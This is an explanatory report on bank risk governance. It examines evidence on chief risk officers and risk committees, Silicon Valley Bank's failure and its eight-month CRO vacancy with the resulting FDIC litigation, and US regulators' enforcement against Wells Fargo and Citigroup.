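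Stulz and colleagues also interviewed the chairs of 14 banks' risk committees in 2017. The chairs dealt mainly with the CRO and regularly spoke to the CRO without the chief executive present, so the researchers concluded that the chairs were not just approving whatever management proposed. But regulatory matters took up about half of meeting time on average, which left less time for risks that the rules didn't cover. The chairs also reported little disagreement with management over risk policy, which could reflect either good discussion before meetings or directors' reluctance to object. Because the chairs were describing their own work, they may have presented it favorably.

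### The right amount of risk

All these tests treat lower risk as success, a standard René Stulz rejects in *Governance, Risk Management, and Risk-Taking in Banks*. He calls a risk good if its reward justifies taking it, as with lending to a sound company, and bad if it doesn't, as with leaving a payments system open to fraud. In his view, a well-governed bank should remove bad risks where this is worth the cost, and take the total amount of risk that maximizes shareholder wealth within the law.

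A bank with a better CRO might cut its losses from fraud and use the savings to support more lending. Its shares could then be as volatile as before, even though its risk management had improved. A CRO might even find that the bank has been taking too little risk. Stulz and colleagues therefore also looked at the Sharpe ratio, which divides a share's return above that of a safe investment by the share's volatility. Banks whose voluntary committees had more experts had higher Sharpe ratios.

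The argument explains why unchanged volatility does not prove that CROs are useless, but it is less reassuring for regulators. A CRO working only for shareholders would approve a bet that enriched them at the expense of the bank's lenders unless a rule prevented it. Stulz's standard allows for such rules, but then the rules, rather than the CRO, protect depositors and taxpayers.

Stulz and Pernell disagree more about what CROs should do than about what CROs did. Stulz regards seeking the best return on risk as good management, while Pernell blames that agenda for the growth of risky derivatives. The dispute depends partly on whether banks can measure risk accurately enough to operate safely near their limits. JPMorgan's traders and Lehman's managers took more risk after their firms changed their risk measures or limits, which favours keeping a margin for error.

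### Why the studies disagree

Ellul and Yerramilli scored the strength of CROs and committees, while Balasubramanyan and colleagues mostly recorded whether a bank had a CRO or committee. By the second measure, a bank could count as having a CRO even if the CRO was junior and nobody consulted them. The Balasubramanyan study is therefore better evidence about appointing a CRO than about giving one power.

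Other reforms may also have hidden a benefit of the committees. Banks faced higher capital requirements, new stress tests and the Volcker rule, which restricted trading for their own profit. Difference-in-differences removes the effect of these reforms only if they affected both groups equally. Banks that already had committees tended to be larger and more complex, so the reforms probably reduced their risk more. This would make the banks that had to add a committee look worse by comparison, even if the committees helped.

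If the earlier correlation instead reflected bank culture, a legal requirement would change little. This explanation fits the gap between voluntary and required committees particularly well. It fits less easily with Ellul and Yerramilli's finding that risk fell when the same bank strengthened its risk function, but that finding was fragile.

Regulators have little reason to expect that requiring banks to appoint a chief risk officer (CRO) and form a risk committee will reduce risk on its own. The case for giving CROs more power remains unproven because the mandates did not test it.

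### A test of power

A better test would change the CRO's power at some banks but not others, for reasons unrelated to the banks' attitudes to risk, while both groups faced the same capital rules and stress tests. The OCC's heightened standards come close, because they protect CROs from removal at large national banks but not at state banks of the same size. The OCC has proposed an exemption that would end this protection at about 30 banks at once.

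Economists could compare changes in risk at the exempted national banks with changes at similar state banks. If protecting risk officers from removal restrains risk, the exempted banks should gradually become riskier than the state banks. If bank culture explains the earlier correlation, the exemption should make little difference. The other reforms would be less likely to hide an effect because they would apply to both groups. The comparison should include exempted banks whose boards keep the vote on dismissal, because leaving them out would bring back the selection problem.

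Even this test would be imperfect, because the exemption would remove many requirements besides the vote on dismissal, state banks have different examiners, and few state banks have more than $50 billion of assets. Share prices would also be a slow and noisy guide. Lists of the decisions that CROs opposed would show sooner whether CROs had lost influence, and economists at the OCC and the Federal Reserve could ask examiners to start collecting these lists before the exemption takes effect.

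## Silicon Valley Bank's eight months without a chief risk officer

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) lost its CRO in April 2022, hired another in December and failed in March 2023. Fortune (2023) drew attention to the vacancy on the day the bank closed, and the vacancy became a popular explanation for the failure. It mattered, but SVB had bought its most dangerous investments and broken its own limits on them while it still had a CRO.

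### How the bank failed

SVB, based in Santa Clara, California, mainly served technology and life sciences companies and the venture capital firms that funded them. Venture funding boomed in 2020 and 2021, and the companies deposited much of the money with SVB. According to the *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) by the Federal Reserve's inspector general, deposits rose from $103.2 billion in 2020 to $191.4 billion in 2021.

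Federal insurance covers $250,000 per depositor, which a company with a payroll easily exceeds. At the end of 2022, 94% of SVB's deposits were uninsured. The average was 41% at other banking groups with more than $100 billion of assets, excluding the very largest, according to *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, a chapter of the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of the failure. A company with $10 million at SVB therefore had a strong reason to withdraw it at the first sign of trouble.

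SVB put much of the new money into US Treasury bonds and mortgage securities backed by government agencies. These were very unlikely to default, but many paid low fixed rates for ten years or more. When market rates rise, investors pay less for older bonds with low rates. The price falls more for bonds with a longer duration, a measure of how long the owner waits for the money. SVB's largest group of bonds, worth about $91 billion, had an average duration of 6.2 years, so each percentage point rise in market rates would cut its value by about 6.2%, or $5.6 billion, compared with SVB's capital of $15.5 billion.

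The Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from 0.25% in March 2022 to 4.5% in December. Over that year, the losses on SVB's bonds grew from about $1.6 billion to $17.7 billion, more than its capital. These losses were "unrealized" because SVB had not sold the bonds. Accounting rules let a bank value bonds at cost if it intends to hold them until they mature, and SVB's official capital ratio still looked better than its peers', at 12% against 10%. A bank can hold such bonds until they repay in full only if its depositors don't withdraw so much money that it has to sell them first.

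Venture funding slowed in 2022, and SVB's customers drew down their deposits to pay their costs. On 8 March 2023, the holding company, SVB Financial Group, announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise $2.25 billion from investors. Depositors took this as a sign of distress, and many of them knew one another or had the same investors. They withdrew $42 billion on 9 March, about a quarter of all deposits. By comparison, Washington Mutual, which failed in 2008, lost $19 billion of deposits over 16 days. SVB expected to lose another $100 billion on 10 March, and California's banking regulator closed it that morning. By May, the FDIC expected the failure to cost its insurance fund about $16.1 billion.

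### The dates of the vacancy

Laura Izurieta stopped serving as CRO on 29 April 2022 and left the company in October, according to its annual proxy statement (SVB, 2023). ThinkAdvisor's *SVB Had No Chief Risk Officer for Months* (2023) reported that talks about her departure began early in 2022. Between April and October, she had a non-executive role that included helping to find a successor.

Moore and Antoncic had both objected to their banks' growth, but the Federal Reserve gave a different reason for Izurieta's departure. Another chapter of its review, *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, describes a year-long programme to prepare SVB for the rules on large banks. Consultants designed the programme, and the board, the managers and the CRO did not notice that it was not working until examiners pointed this out in late 2021. The bank and its supervisors both concluded that the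 CRO lacked the experience for a bank of SVB's size, and Greg Becker, the chief executive, indicated in February 2022 that he intended to find a replacement.

The successor was Kim Olson, formerly a senior risk officer at the Japanese bank Sumitomo Mitsui and before that a bank supervisor. The company said that Olson took over in December 2022, according to Bloomberg Law's *SVB's Lack of Risk Officer Emerges as Focus for Fed, Lawyers* (2023). The proxy statement also lists Olson among the executives who joined in 2022, and the Federal Reserve wrote that the search lasted until December. Some accounts place the appointment in January because SVB (2023) announced it in a press release on 4 January 2023. Depending on the day in December, the post was empty for between seven and eight months.

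In the meantime, a committee of senior risk officers ran the risk department. Many were new, and supervisors noted that August that they were still making their first assessments of the bank.

The arrangement also created a conflict of interest. A CRO normally judges the work of the officers in charge of particular risks, but these officers now had to judge their own work and one another's. Any of them who hoped for the permanent job had a reason not to annoy Becker, who was looking for the new CRO. The conflict would have been worse if the stand-in had been the chief financial officer, whose treasury managed the bonds. But a committee of newcomers was in a weak position to restrain the chief financial officer.

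### Broken limits and a new assumption

SVB measured its interest-rate risk in two main ways. One estimated net interest income, the interest it would earn minus the interest it would pay, usually over the next year. This estimate looked healthy when rates rose, because many of SVB's loans had floating rates and most of its deposits paid no interest. The other measure, economic value of equity, compared the present value of everything the bank would receive with that of everything it would pay, however far in the future. Higher rates made this measure look bad because they reduced the value of SVB's long-dated bonds.

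The board's risk appetite statement included only the income measure, and only for a gradual fall in rates of one percentage point, so it did not cover the rise in rates that led to the bank's failure.

SVB had limits on the economic value measure elsewhere, and it had breached them on and off since 2017, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*. One of the bank's charts showed it over the limits for most of the period between September 2020 and October 2022. Managers reported the breaches to the board's risk committee, but the Federal Reserve found no evidence that they told the full board. By early 2023, seven of the twelve directors sat on the committee, including the board's chair, so if the other five didn't know about the breaches, the committee was partly at fault.

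In April 2022, SVB dealt with the breach by lengthening its model's assumption about how long depositors would leave their money in the bank. It based the change on a consultant's study and its own analysis, which the Federal Reserve considered poor support. Rising interest rates usually encourage customers to move their money sooner, and many of SVB's deposits were too new to have much history.

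A simplified example shows why this change reduced the measured risk. Suppose a bank has $200 billion of assets with an average duration of three years. A one-percentage-point rise in rates reduces their value by about 3%, or $6 billion. The bank also has $180 billion of low-interest deposits, which become more valuable to it when rates rise because replacing them would cost more. If the bank models the deposits with a duration of one year, they offset 1%, or $1.8 billion, and the measured loss is $4.2 billion. With a duration of two years, they offset $3.6 billion and the measured loss falls to $2.4 billion. If the bank's limit were $3 billion, the new assumption would bring it back into compliance without selling any bonds.

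SVB's new assumption helped only temporarily, because rates kept rising and the bank breached its limits again. It was also removing its hedges, contracts that would have gained value as rates rose. Its executives worried that a recession would lower rates and that the hedges would then reduce its income. The bank began removing the hedges in March 2022, at a profit, and in July it removed the last of those protecting its income from higher rates.

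SVB treated its shortage of cash in much the same way. From July 2022, it repeatedly failed its own stress tests, which estimated whether it could meet withdrawals in a crisis. At the end of August, it was about $18 billion short of the cash it would need in a 30-day crisis. In October it loosened two assumptions in the test, which reduced the cash it appeared to need by about $13 billion. It also started to borrow more and arrange new sources of funding, but had not finished by March 2023.

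### A busy risk committee

SVB's formal arrangements looked respectable during the vacancy. The CRO's post reported directly to the risk committee, whose members were all independent directors, and administratively to the chief executive. SVB's *2023 Proxy Statement* (2023) records that the committee met 18 times in 2022, while the full board met 10 times. Banking Dive noted that the committee's total was more than double its previous number of meetings. In April, the bank raised committee members' annual fee from $12,000 to $25,000.

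Ellul and Yerramilli's index would have given SVB credit for such an active committee. But in May 2022, examiners found the board's oversight of risk management inadequate. They said the directors lacked experience managing risk at large financial institutions and board committees did not sufficiently challenge the information managers gave them. Some of the extra meetings may have dealt with answering the examiners rather than with bonds and deposits. The full board received its first substantial report on falling deposits in November.

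The directors also gave executives little incentive to manage risk. Senior managers' pay depended on short-term earnings and share returns and included no risk measures. According to Law360's *SVB's CEO Was Paid Millions As Risk Rating Slid, Judge Told*, Becker acknowledged in court in 2026 that he had received multimillion-dollar payouts and sold nearly $30 million of shares while regulators were downgrading the bank's risk management.

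### Which rules applied

SVB was a California-chartered bank that belonged to the Federal Reserve System, so the Federal Reserve and the state supervised it, and the OCC's heightened standards did not apply. Regulation YY applied to its holding company, whose average assets passed $100 billion in June 2021, but the company had until 1 July 2022 to comply. The vacancy therefore probably broke no rule in its first two months, but it did in the remaining five or six.

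Supervisors knew about the breach and could have cited it in an urgent written finding. After consulting staff in Washington, they decided not to, because SVB was searching for someone with the right experience. That reason was defensible in July but had weakened by November. Britain's 12-week rule would have required SVB to submit a candidate by late July.

Regulation YY does not require a vote to dismiss a CRO, but that made little difference at SVB. Fortune reported that SVB had already made its risk committee responsible for hiring, evaluating and dismissing the CRO, and supervisors shared the bank's doubts about Izurieta.

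The Federal Reserve's first stress test of SVB was not due until 2024. Under the rules in force before 2019, SVB's regulatory capital would have been $1.9 billion lower at the end of 2022, because the bank would have had to deduct unrealized losses on bonds it might sell.

### Whether the vacancy caused the failure

If the vacancy had caused the failure, the main mistakes should date from after 29 April 2022. Most of them came earlier.

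| Date | Event | CRO |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 onwards | SVB breaches its long-term interest-rate limits on and off | In post |
| 2018–2021 | Bonds that SVB plans to hold to maturity grow from $15 billion to $98 billion | In post |
| November 2021 | Examiners issue six findings on SVB's management of its cash and funding | In post |
| March 2022 | SVB starts removing its hedges | In post |
| April 2022 | SVB lengthens the assumed life of its deposits | Izurieta steps down on 29 April |
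| July 2022 | SVB removes the last of the hedges against higher rates and starts failing its cash stress tests | Vacant |
| August 2022 | Supervisors downgrade SVB's management | Vacant |
| October 2022 | SVB loosens the assumptions in its cash stress test | Vacant |
| December 2022 | Olson takes over | In post |
| March 2023 | Depositors run and the bank fails | In post |

Even the change to the deposit model started before the vacancy, since SVB discussed it with supervisors in January 2022. The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* mentions an internal report from late 2021 that already showed the bank exceeding its long-term interest-rate limits.

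Examiners had also criticized SVB's risk department while it had a CRO. In April 2020 they described it as immature and short of authority, tools and resources. In March 2022, when Izurieta was still CRO, they began the review that led to three urgent findings in May on the board, the risk programme and internal audit. When SVB failed, it had 31 open findings on its safety and soundness, about three times as many as similar banks. Some were matters requiring attention (MRAs), which are confidential written findings that a bank must correct, and others required immediate action. Some findings had been open since August 2021, according to the Federal Reserve.

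The new CRO, Olson, had about ten weeks before the bank failed, and the board's papers for January and February 2023 show no growing interest in the restructuring that SVB rushed through in March. Blaming a newcomer for this would be unfair, but the lack of interest suggests that filling the post in, say, October would not have been enough by itself.

### What a strong risk officer could still have done

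A better argument that the vacancy mattered is that most of the bond losses arose during 2022. An experienced CRO who arrived that May could have opposed the removal of the remaining hedges in July and asked for new ones. A hedge covering $20 billion of bonds with SVB's average duration would have gained roughly $1.2 billion for each further percentage point rise in rates. It would not have recovered SVB's earlier losses, since market rates had started rising before the vacancy.

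The CRO could also have rejected the new deposit assumption and told the full board that the bank had been breaching its limits for years. The directors would then have had to choose between reducing the risk and openly accepting it.

Raising capital early might have helped most, because it would not have required predicting interest rates. SVB's shares closed at $497.67 on 2 May 2022 and $239.50 on 25 October. Raising $2.25 billion would have taken about 4.5 million new shares at the May price and 9.4 million at the October price. An announcement could still have worried depositors, as it did in 2023, but in May 2022 the bank's losses were much smaller and it would have had more time to explain them.

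Finally, a CRO could have made sure the bank was ready to borrow in an emergency. In 2022, SVB did not test its ability to borrow from the Federal Reserve, and it had too little collateral in place there when the run began. The Federal Reserve thought better preparation would probably not have prevented the failure but could have made it more orderly.

All of this depends on whether the executives would have listened. SVB's financial risk group, which was supposed to challenge the people managing the bonds, mostly collaborated with them. According to Law360's *Ex-SVB Exec Recounts Pressure For 'More Yield' At FDIC Trial*, the bank's former head of investments testified that he had felt pressure from the chief financial officer to add riskier assets with higher yields. The risk committee already knew the bank was breaching its limits and had not stopped it. A new CRO would have needed the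 committee's support to oppose a profitable strategy at a bank where risk had no effect on executives' bonuses.

The vacancy is best seen as a lost chance to limit the damage. It was also a sign of a wider problem, because SVB had grown to more than $200 billion in assets before it looked for a CRO with experience at that scale.

### The lawsuits

The most important court decision so far came from a dispute over about $1.71 billion that SVB's parent company had on deposit at the bank when it failed. The FDIC kept the money, and a trust acting for the bankrupt parent's creditors sued to get it back. The FDIC replied that the parent had helped mismanage the bank through directors and officers who served both companies. According to an order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the FDIC's allegations included buying billions of dollars of long-dated bonds at low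 rates, selling hedges and paying a $294 million dividend.

In February 2026, Judge Beth Labson Freeman ruled that the court could judge SVB's former officers by ordinary negligence, which is easier to prove than the gross negligence standard they had argued for, as Bloomberg Government's *Ex-SVB Officers Lose FDIC Fight to Use Stronger Liability Shield* (2026) reported. Lehman's officers had benefited from the gross negligence standard in Delaware. California law protects directors more than officers. A CRO is normally an officer, so a CRO in California could be liable for carelessness that the law would excuse in the directors who received the CRO's reports.

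The trial took three weeks in July. SVB's former treasurer defended the bank's leaders, testifying that he had never seen anyone take actions he believed endangered it, according to Law360's *Ex-SVB Treasurer Says No Risky Actions Taken Before Failure*. Freeman disagreed in a 206-page decision on 28 August. The judge found that managers had negligently put yield ahead of safety, Williams (2026) reported in *FDIC won't have to return $1.71 billion to SVB creditors*. Freeman also accepted an expert's estimate, which the trust had not rebutted, that the bank lost at least $4.52 billion on its securities as a result, according to Octus, a financial news service. Because this loss exceeded the parent's claim, the FDIC could keep the money. Freeman rejected the trust's argument that the FDIC was to blame for selling the bonds at a loss, according to PYMNTS's *Judge Blocks SVB Parent From Shifting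 $1.71 Billion Loss to FDIC*.

That decision settled who should keep the deposit but did not order any executive to pay damages. In a separate case, the FDIC sued Becker, the former chief financial officer Daniel Beck and more than a dozen other officers and directors in January 2025, alleging gross negligence and breaches of their duties to the bank. Judge Noël Wise allowed the case to proceed in October 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-SVB Executives Must Face FDIC Lawsuit Over Bank's Failure* (2025). The ruling meant only that the FDIC's allegations, if true, could support a claim. The case was still pending at the end of August 2026.

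Shareholders have a third case, also before Wise, who in June 2025 refused to dismiss any of it. In August 2026, Wise let them add claims against KPMG, the bank's auditor, according to *In re SVB Financial Group Securities Litigation*, a page by the shareholders' lawyers, BLB&G.

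## What regulators do when risk management stays deficient

When Silicon Valley Bank failed, it had 31 open findings from its examiners, but none had led to a fine or a public order. American regulators usually give a bank several chances to correct a weakness before they punish it. At the largest banks, the process can take most of a decade.

### The steps of enforcement

Under the OCC's manual *Bank Enforcement Actions and Related Matters* (2026), in force since 27 August, staff should intervene no more than necessary. They can skip steps in an emergency, and regulators often take several steps at once.

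| Step | What triggers it | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Examiner's finding (MRA) | An imprudent practice that could do the bank material financial harm, or a substantive breach of law | Some of SVB's findings had been open for 19 months when it failed |
| Lower rating | Examiners' judgment of the bank, especially its management | SVB's came a year after the oldest of those findings |
| Memorandum of understanding | Failure to correct an MRA in time | The OCC aims to propose it within 180 days of starting the examination that showed the need for it |
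| Consent order | An unsafe or unsound practice, a substantive breach of law, or a breach of an earlier order | Same 180-day target; directors then have 30 days to sign |
| Fine | A breach of law or of an order, or reckless conduct | Citigroup: with its 2020 order, and again 45 months later |
| Limit on growth | Weaknesses serious enough for regulators to write a limit into an order | Wells Fargo: 17 months after its first orders over false accounts |
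| Action against an individual | Misconduct that harms the bank or its depositors, or enriches the person | A Wells Fargo risk officer: charges 41 months after leaving the post, and a settlement 69 months after that |

A downgrade is confidential, but it can affect a bank even without a formal order. Examiners grade a bank from 1 (best) to 5 on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and exposure to market risk, and then overall. A bank whose management or overall grade falls to 3 generally stops counting as "well managed". According to *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, that status affects which financial businesses the bank's parent may run and how fast regulators process its applications. A chief executive planning an acquisition therefore has a reason to fix the risk department before regulators issue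 an order.

A memorandum of understanding is private, and no court can enforce it. If a bank ignores one, the OCC has strong evidence for a consent order, a cease-and-desist order that the directors agree to sign. If they refuse, the OCC can file charges and take the case to an administrative law judge. A federal court can enforce the resulting order, and a wilful breach is grounds for closing the bank. Regulators are unlikely to close a bank with $2 trillion of assets over its risk reports, so a limit on growth is probably the harshest credible threat to a bank of that size.

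If a large bank's risk management is seriously deficient but seems unlikely to cause material financial harm, the OCC can also send the bank a notice of deficiency under section 39, which authorizes the heightened standards. The OCC does not treat a failure to meet those standards as a violation of law, so the failure alone is not enough for a consent order.

### Wells Fargo's asset cap

Thousands of Wells Fargo employees opened millions of unauthorised accounts under pressure to meet sales goals. The OCC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued orders in September 2016, and penalties totalled $190 million, according to American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0*.

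On 2 February 2018, the Federal Reserve issued an *Order to Cease and Desist* (2018) against Wells Fargo. It found that the company had pursued sales and growth without making sure that managers had built adequate risk management, and gave it 60 days to submit two plans.

In one plan, the board had to explain how it would keep the bank's strategy within the risk the bank could manage, and how it would hold senior managers to account. It also had to make sure that the risk function had enough "stature, authority, and resources", a phrase that closely follows the Basel Committee's wording. Staff who oversaw compliance and operational risk had to be independent of the businesses, with separate reporting lines to the CRO and to the board or one of its committees. Executives' pay had to reflect broken rules and bad outcomes.

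The other plan covered how Wells Fargo tested its controls, estimated what operational failures could cost in a crisis, and compensated customers it had harmed. The Federal Reserve (2018) announced that the bank had also agreed to replace four directors within the year.

The bank could not grow beyond its size at the end of 2017, which Banking Dive put at $1.95 trillion in assets, until it had carried out both plans and completed an outside review to the Federal Reserve's satisfaction. The limit applied to its average assets over two consecutive quarters, so it could hold $1.97 trillion in one quarter if it had held $1.93 trillion in the quarter before.

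Unlike a one-time fine, an asset cap costs a bank more each year it stays in place. Suppose Wells Fargo would otherwise have grown by 5% a year and earned 1% on its assets. The cap would reduce its annual profit by about $1 billion after one year and about $8 billion after seven. The actual cost was probably lower, since a capped bank can drop its least profitable loans and earn more from fees, but few fines come close to it.

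The outside review was due by 30 September 2018, less than eight months after the order. The Federal Reserve lifted the cap on 3 June 2025.

The Federal Reserve (2025) judged that by then the bank had made substantial progress and met every condition for removing the cap. Outside experts had reviewed the changes to the board's oversight and the risk programme, and the Federal Reserve had made its own assessment. Its announcement did not describe any specific change in the CRO's powers or any business that the rebuilt risk function had stopped, so outsiders mostly have to trust the regulator's judgment that the function now works.

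The rest of the order stayed in force for another nine months. It required a second outside review, once the changes were routine at the bank, to test whether they worked and would last. The Federal Reserve (2026) ended the order on 5 March 2026 and noted that the repairs had taken nearly a decade.

### Citigroup's slow repairs

Citigroup has never had such a cap, and its repairs have also taken years. On 7 October 2020, the Federal Reserve and the OCC ordered it to submit plans for better risk management, compliance, data and internal controls, according to Citigroup's *Current Report on Form 8-K* (2020). Its national bank, Citibank, also paid a $400 million penalty.

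Data was the hardest part. A CRO cannot enforce a limit on lending to one company if the bank's computers record that company under several names. Mark Mason, Citigroup's chief financial officer, blamed systems that the bank had "never fully integrated", according to Fortune's *Citigroup CFO tells Goldman Sachs audience why his bank failed to meet regulatory requirements* (2024).

In late 2023, the Federal Reserve sent Citigroup three notices about how it measured the risk that its derivatives counterparties would default. Around the same time, Citigroup's internal auditors found that some of the bank's fixes were inadequate, according to the Reuters report *Citi hit by new Fed rebuke setbacks on consent orders*.

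In July 2024 the regulators fined the company about $136 million more. The Federal Reserve had found that Citigroup broke the 2020 order by missing milestones in its own approved plan, according to Insurance Journal's *Regulators Fine Citi $136M for Failing to Fix Longstanding Data Issues* (2024). The OCC amended its order to make Citibank show every quarter that it was devoting enough resources to the work. Citigroup's chief executive, Jane Fraser, conceded in *Statement from Citi CEO Jane Fraser on Regulatory Actions* that progress on data had been too slow and promised to spend whatever was necessary.

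Citigroup's two rounds of fines totaled about $536 million. Its trading division alone took in more than $7 billion of revenue in the first quarter of 2026, so the fines by themselves gave the company only a modest incentive to fix the problems quickly.

Regulators have since eased the pressure. The OCC withdrew its 2024 amendment in December 2025 (American Banker, *Citi exits 2024 enforcement action*), and the Federal Reserve closed urgent notices on risk controls. By the spring, Citigroup (2026) reported that 90% of its repair programmes were at or near their targets. But the 2020 orders were still in force in October 2026, and the bank aimed to send regulators an internal audit by the first quarter of 2027 in the hope of ending them (PYMNTS, *Citi Readies Audit to Seek End of Federal Oversight and Speed Growth*, 2026).

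It is hard to tell how much of this progress reflects better controls and how much reflects an easier test for closing notices. Zawya's *US Fed terminates Citi notices that demanded bank improve risk controls* reports that in October 2025 a senior Federal Reserve official told examiners to close urgent notices promptly once a bank's internal auditors were satisfied, provided the Federal Reserve rated the auditors' work as satisfactory. Citigroup might well have passed the older test too, but the public record doesn't show whether it would have.

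### The case against Claudia Russ Anderson

American regulators have seldom had to prove a case against a risk executive, because most of those they accuse settle. Claudia Russ Anderson went more than five years without settling. From 2004 to 2016, she was the group risk officer of Wells Fargo's community bank, the division that ran its branches. She was never Wells Fargo's CRO. Her unit belonged to the first line of defense, and she reported to the head of the community bank, Carrie Tolstedt. From 2013 she also had a weaker, "dotted-line" relationship with the CRO, Michael Loughlin.

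The OCC's *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025) found that Russ Anderson had known the sales goals were unreasonable and were driving staff to misconduct. Bank policy required her to challenge the pay scheme behind those goals and to alert Tolstedt and Loughlin. The OCC found that she had done neither, had played down the problem, and had run weak controls. It thought she should have pressed for a rule against dismissing people who missed their goals and for withholding sales credit on doubtful accounts.

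The OCC also found that she had misled its examiners in 2015. When they asked how many employees the bank had dismissed for sales misconduct, she told them about 30, and later about another 160. She knew that the bank was dismissing 1,000 or more a year.

Russ Anderson replied that the misconduct was confined to a few "hotspots", that she had challenged the goals in conversation, and that other executives already knew about the problem. She had no power to lower the goals alone, and she argued that even Tolstedt would have been ignored or replaced for proposing to abolish them. The OCC answered that she still had a duty to object.

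Her claim that she had little power is plausible, and Antoncic might have recognised it. It is a weaker answer to the charge about the examiners, because they had the power she lacked. She maintained that the OCC already had the dismissal figures, and complained that the judge had excluded evidence of what the agency knew.

The OCC brought charges in January 2020, seeking a ban from the industry and a $5 million penalty. After a 38-day hearing, the judge recommended a $10 million penalty in December 2022. The acting Comptroller, Michael Hsu, imposed that penalty and the ban on 14 January 2025.

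In October 2025, shortly before a federal appeals court was due to hear her case, the OCC settled with her without a fine. It replaced the ban with a personal cease-and-desist order, which the OCC (2025) listed that November. She may work at a bank again if she gives its president or chief executive a copy of the order. Two former Wells Fargo audit executives, whom the OCC had ordered to pay $8.5 million in total, settled the same year for $150,000.

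Russ Anderson's lawyers told American Banker that the settlement proved the case had no merit. The retired judge, Christopher McNeil, suspected that the OCC expected little support from the appeals courts. The OCC maintained that its actions were warranted and pointed out that Russ Anderson had lost millions of dollars of past pay. It had collected more than $43 million from former executives, including $17.5 million from John Stumpf, the chief executive.

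The case therefore produced no appeals court ruling on whether regulators may punish a risk officer for failing to object. It also gives accused executives a reason to fight. Loughlin settled early and paid $1.25 million, while Russ Anderson, whom the OCC accused of worse misconduct, held out and paid no fine. But Wells Fargo's insurance covered her legal costs, and few people could have held out so long without that support.

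### The policy on persistent weaknesses

In May 2023 the OCC tried to make the later steps of enforcement more predictable at banks that kept failing to improve. It added an appendix to its enforcement manual on banks with "persistent weaknesses". ABA Banking Journal (2023) set out the signs the OCC would look for:

- an overall or management rating of 3 or worse for more than three years, or three or more poor assessments of risk management over the same period
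- failure to complete everything required by a formal order in good time
- several enforcement actions within about three years.

Under its enforcement policy, the OCC could restrict a bank's growth, activities or dividends, or require more capital. If that failed, it could make the bank shrink or sell businesses. The policy generally applied only to banks under the heightened standards, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Updated Enforcement Action Policies and Procedures Manual* (2023).

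The appendix gave the OCC no new legal powers, but it gave directors warning that their bank could lose part of its business if they delayed fixing deficiencies. The agency used it cautiously, if at all. Citibank seems to have met the second test by July 2024, but the OCC responded with a fine and the quarterly check on resources, and did not restrict the bank's growth.

The OCC (2026) removed the policy when it rewrote the manual, deleting the appendix on 27 August and rescinding the bulletin that had announced it. The agency can still write a growth limit into a cease-and-desist order, and examiners must label repeat findings as such, which makes tougher action more likely. But a bank's directors, and its CRO when asking for money, can no longer cite three years of poor ratings as the point when restrictions become likely.

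### Paperwork and repair

Banks complain that orders, like the heightened standards, reward documentation. To satisfy an order, a bank writes a plan, adopts policies, collects proof that staff followed them and waits for examiners to check the file. Reviews of old customer files have been especially costly and, according to Crowell & Moring, have dominated banks' remediation budgets.

In August 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks. Comptroller Jonathan Gould named "policies, process, documentation" among the concerns that should come second (OCC, 2026). Examiners now need specific grounds and senior approval to require a review of old files. They can close a finding without waiting to see whether the fix lasts, and end an order once the bank has met the order's essential requirements, even if minor ones remain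 unmet.

In 2023, the OCC argued that a bank's failure to correct persistent weaknesses should have consequences, and that publishing them would encourage better management. The Federal Reserve's order on Wells Fargo also addressed the complaint about paperwork by including a second review that tested whether the changes worked.

Wells Fargo's history partly supports the regulators. In 2013, false accounts would have looked like a nonfinancial problem because the fees involved were tiny for a bank of that size. Some of the best early evidence was in routine records, such as counts of dismissals and calls to the ethics line. The banks' complaint is fairer when an order keeps adding tasks that nobody connects with a risk.

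Both companies put large efforts into their risk functions under these orders, but two banks with different problems are too few to show whether a growth cap speeds up repairs. Wells Fargo took more than seven years to get its cap lifted, while Citigroup, which has had no cap, has been under its orders for just over six years. A cap may still help a CRO inside the bank, because the head of every business that wants to grow then has a reason to want the risk department's work finished, though also a reason to call it finished too soon.

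The OCC now requires examiners to rely substantially on a bank's internal auditors if it rates them satisfactory, so the quality of those auditors matters. Citigroup's auditors found inadequate repairs in 2023, but Wells Fargo's chief auditor was one of the two audit executives whom the OCC penalised over the false accounts.

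## Why a risk officer's independence depends on bank supervisors

Orders as severe as the one against Wells Fargo are rare. Supervisors usually help a CRO earlier and in private, because examiners are the only outsiders who regularly see the CRO's work and can make the bank act on it. Since late 2025 the three federal banking agencies have moved to restrain their examiners, particularly on weak governance, so American CROs may soon get less of this help.

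### How an examiner strengthens an objection

In the dispute over office loans, suppose the chief executive sides with the lending business and the directors let the decision stand. The chief risk officer, who expected a recession to cost the bank $500 million, has no options left inside the bank. But examiners read the reports that went to the risk committee, and they can meet the officer without other executives present. They can then ask the lenders to justify their estimate. If the answer is poor, they can issue a matter requiring attention (MRA), which requires the bank to act on the warning it ignored.

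A chief executive who knows that bank examiners will read the risk officer's written objections has a reason to take them seriously, even if the officer never complains to anyone.

Examiners can also ask why a CRO left, and those who have met the CRO every few months are well placed to judge the bank's explanation. The Financial Services Authority heard Moore's complaint about HBOS only after he knew he was losing his job, so it was easy to see as a personal grievance.

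Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, suggested that risk managers and supervisors might be natural allies. A bank's managers do not bear all the costs that its failure would impose on others, so supervisors want it to take less risk than managers do. Risk managers may be closer to the supervisors' view than to that of the people running the businesses. More attention from supervisors could therefore give risk managers more influence inside the bank.

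### When the CRO works for the examiners

Relying on supervisors for authority has drawbacks. A CRO who wins arguments by saying that examiners will insist never has to persuade colleagues that a loan is bad. They may come to see the risk department as just passing on regulators' demands, and stop listening to it once examiners lose interest.

Satisfying examiners also takes time. The risk committee chairs whom Stulz and colleagues interviewed spent about half their meetings on regulatory matters. A CRO can complete the paperwork for every examiner finding while the bank's risks keep growing.

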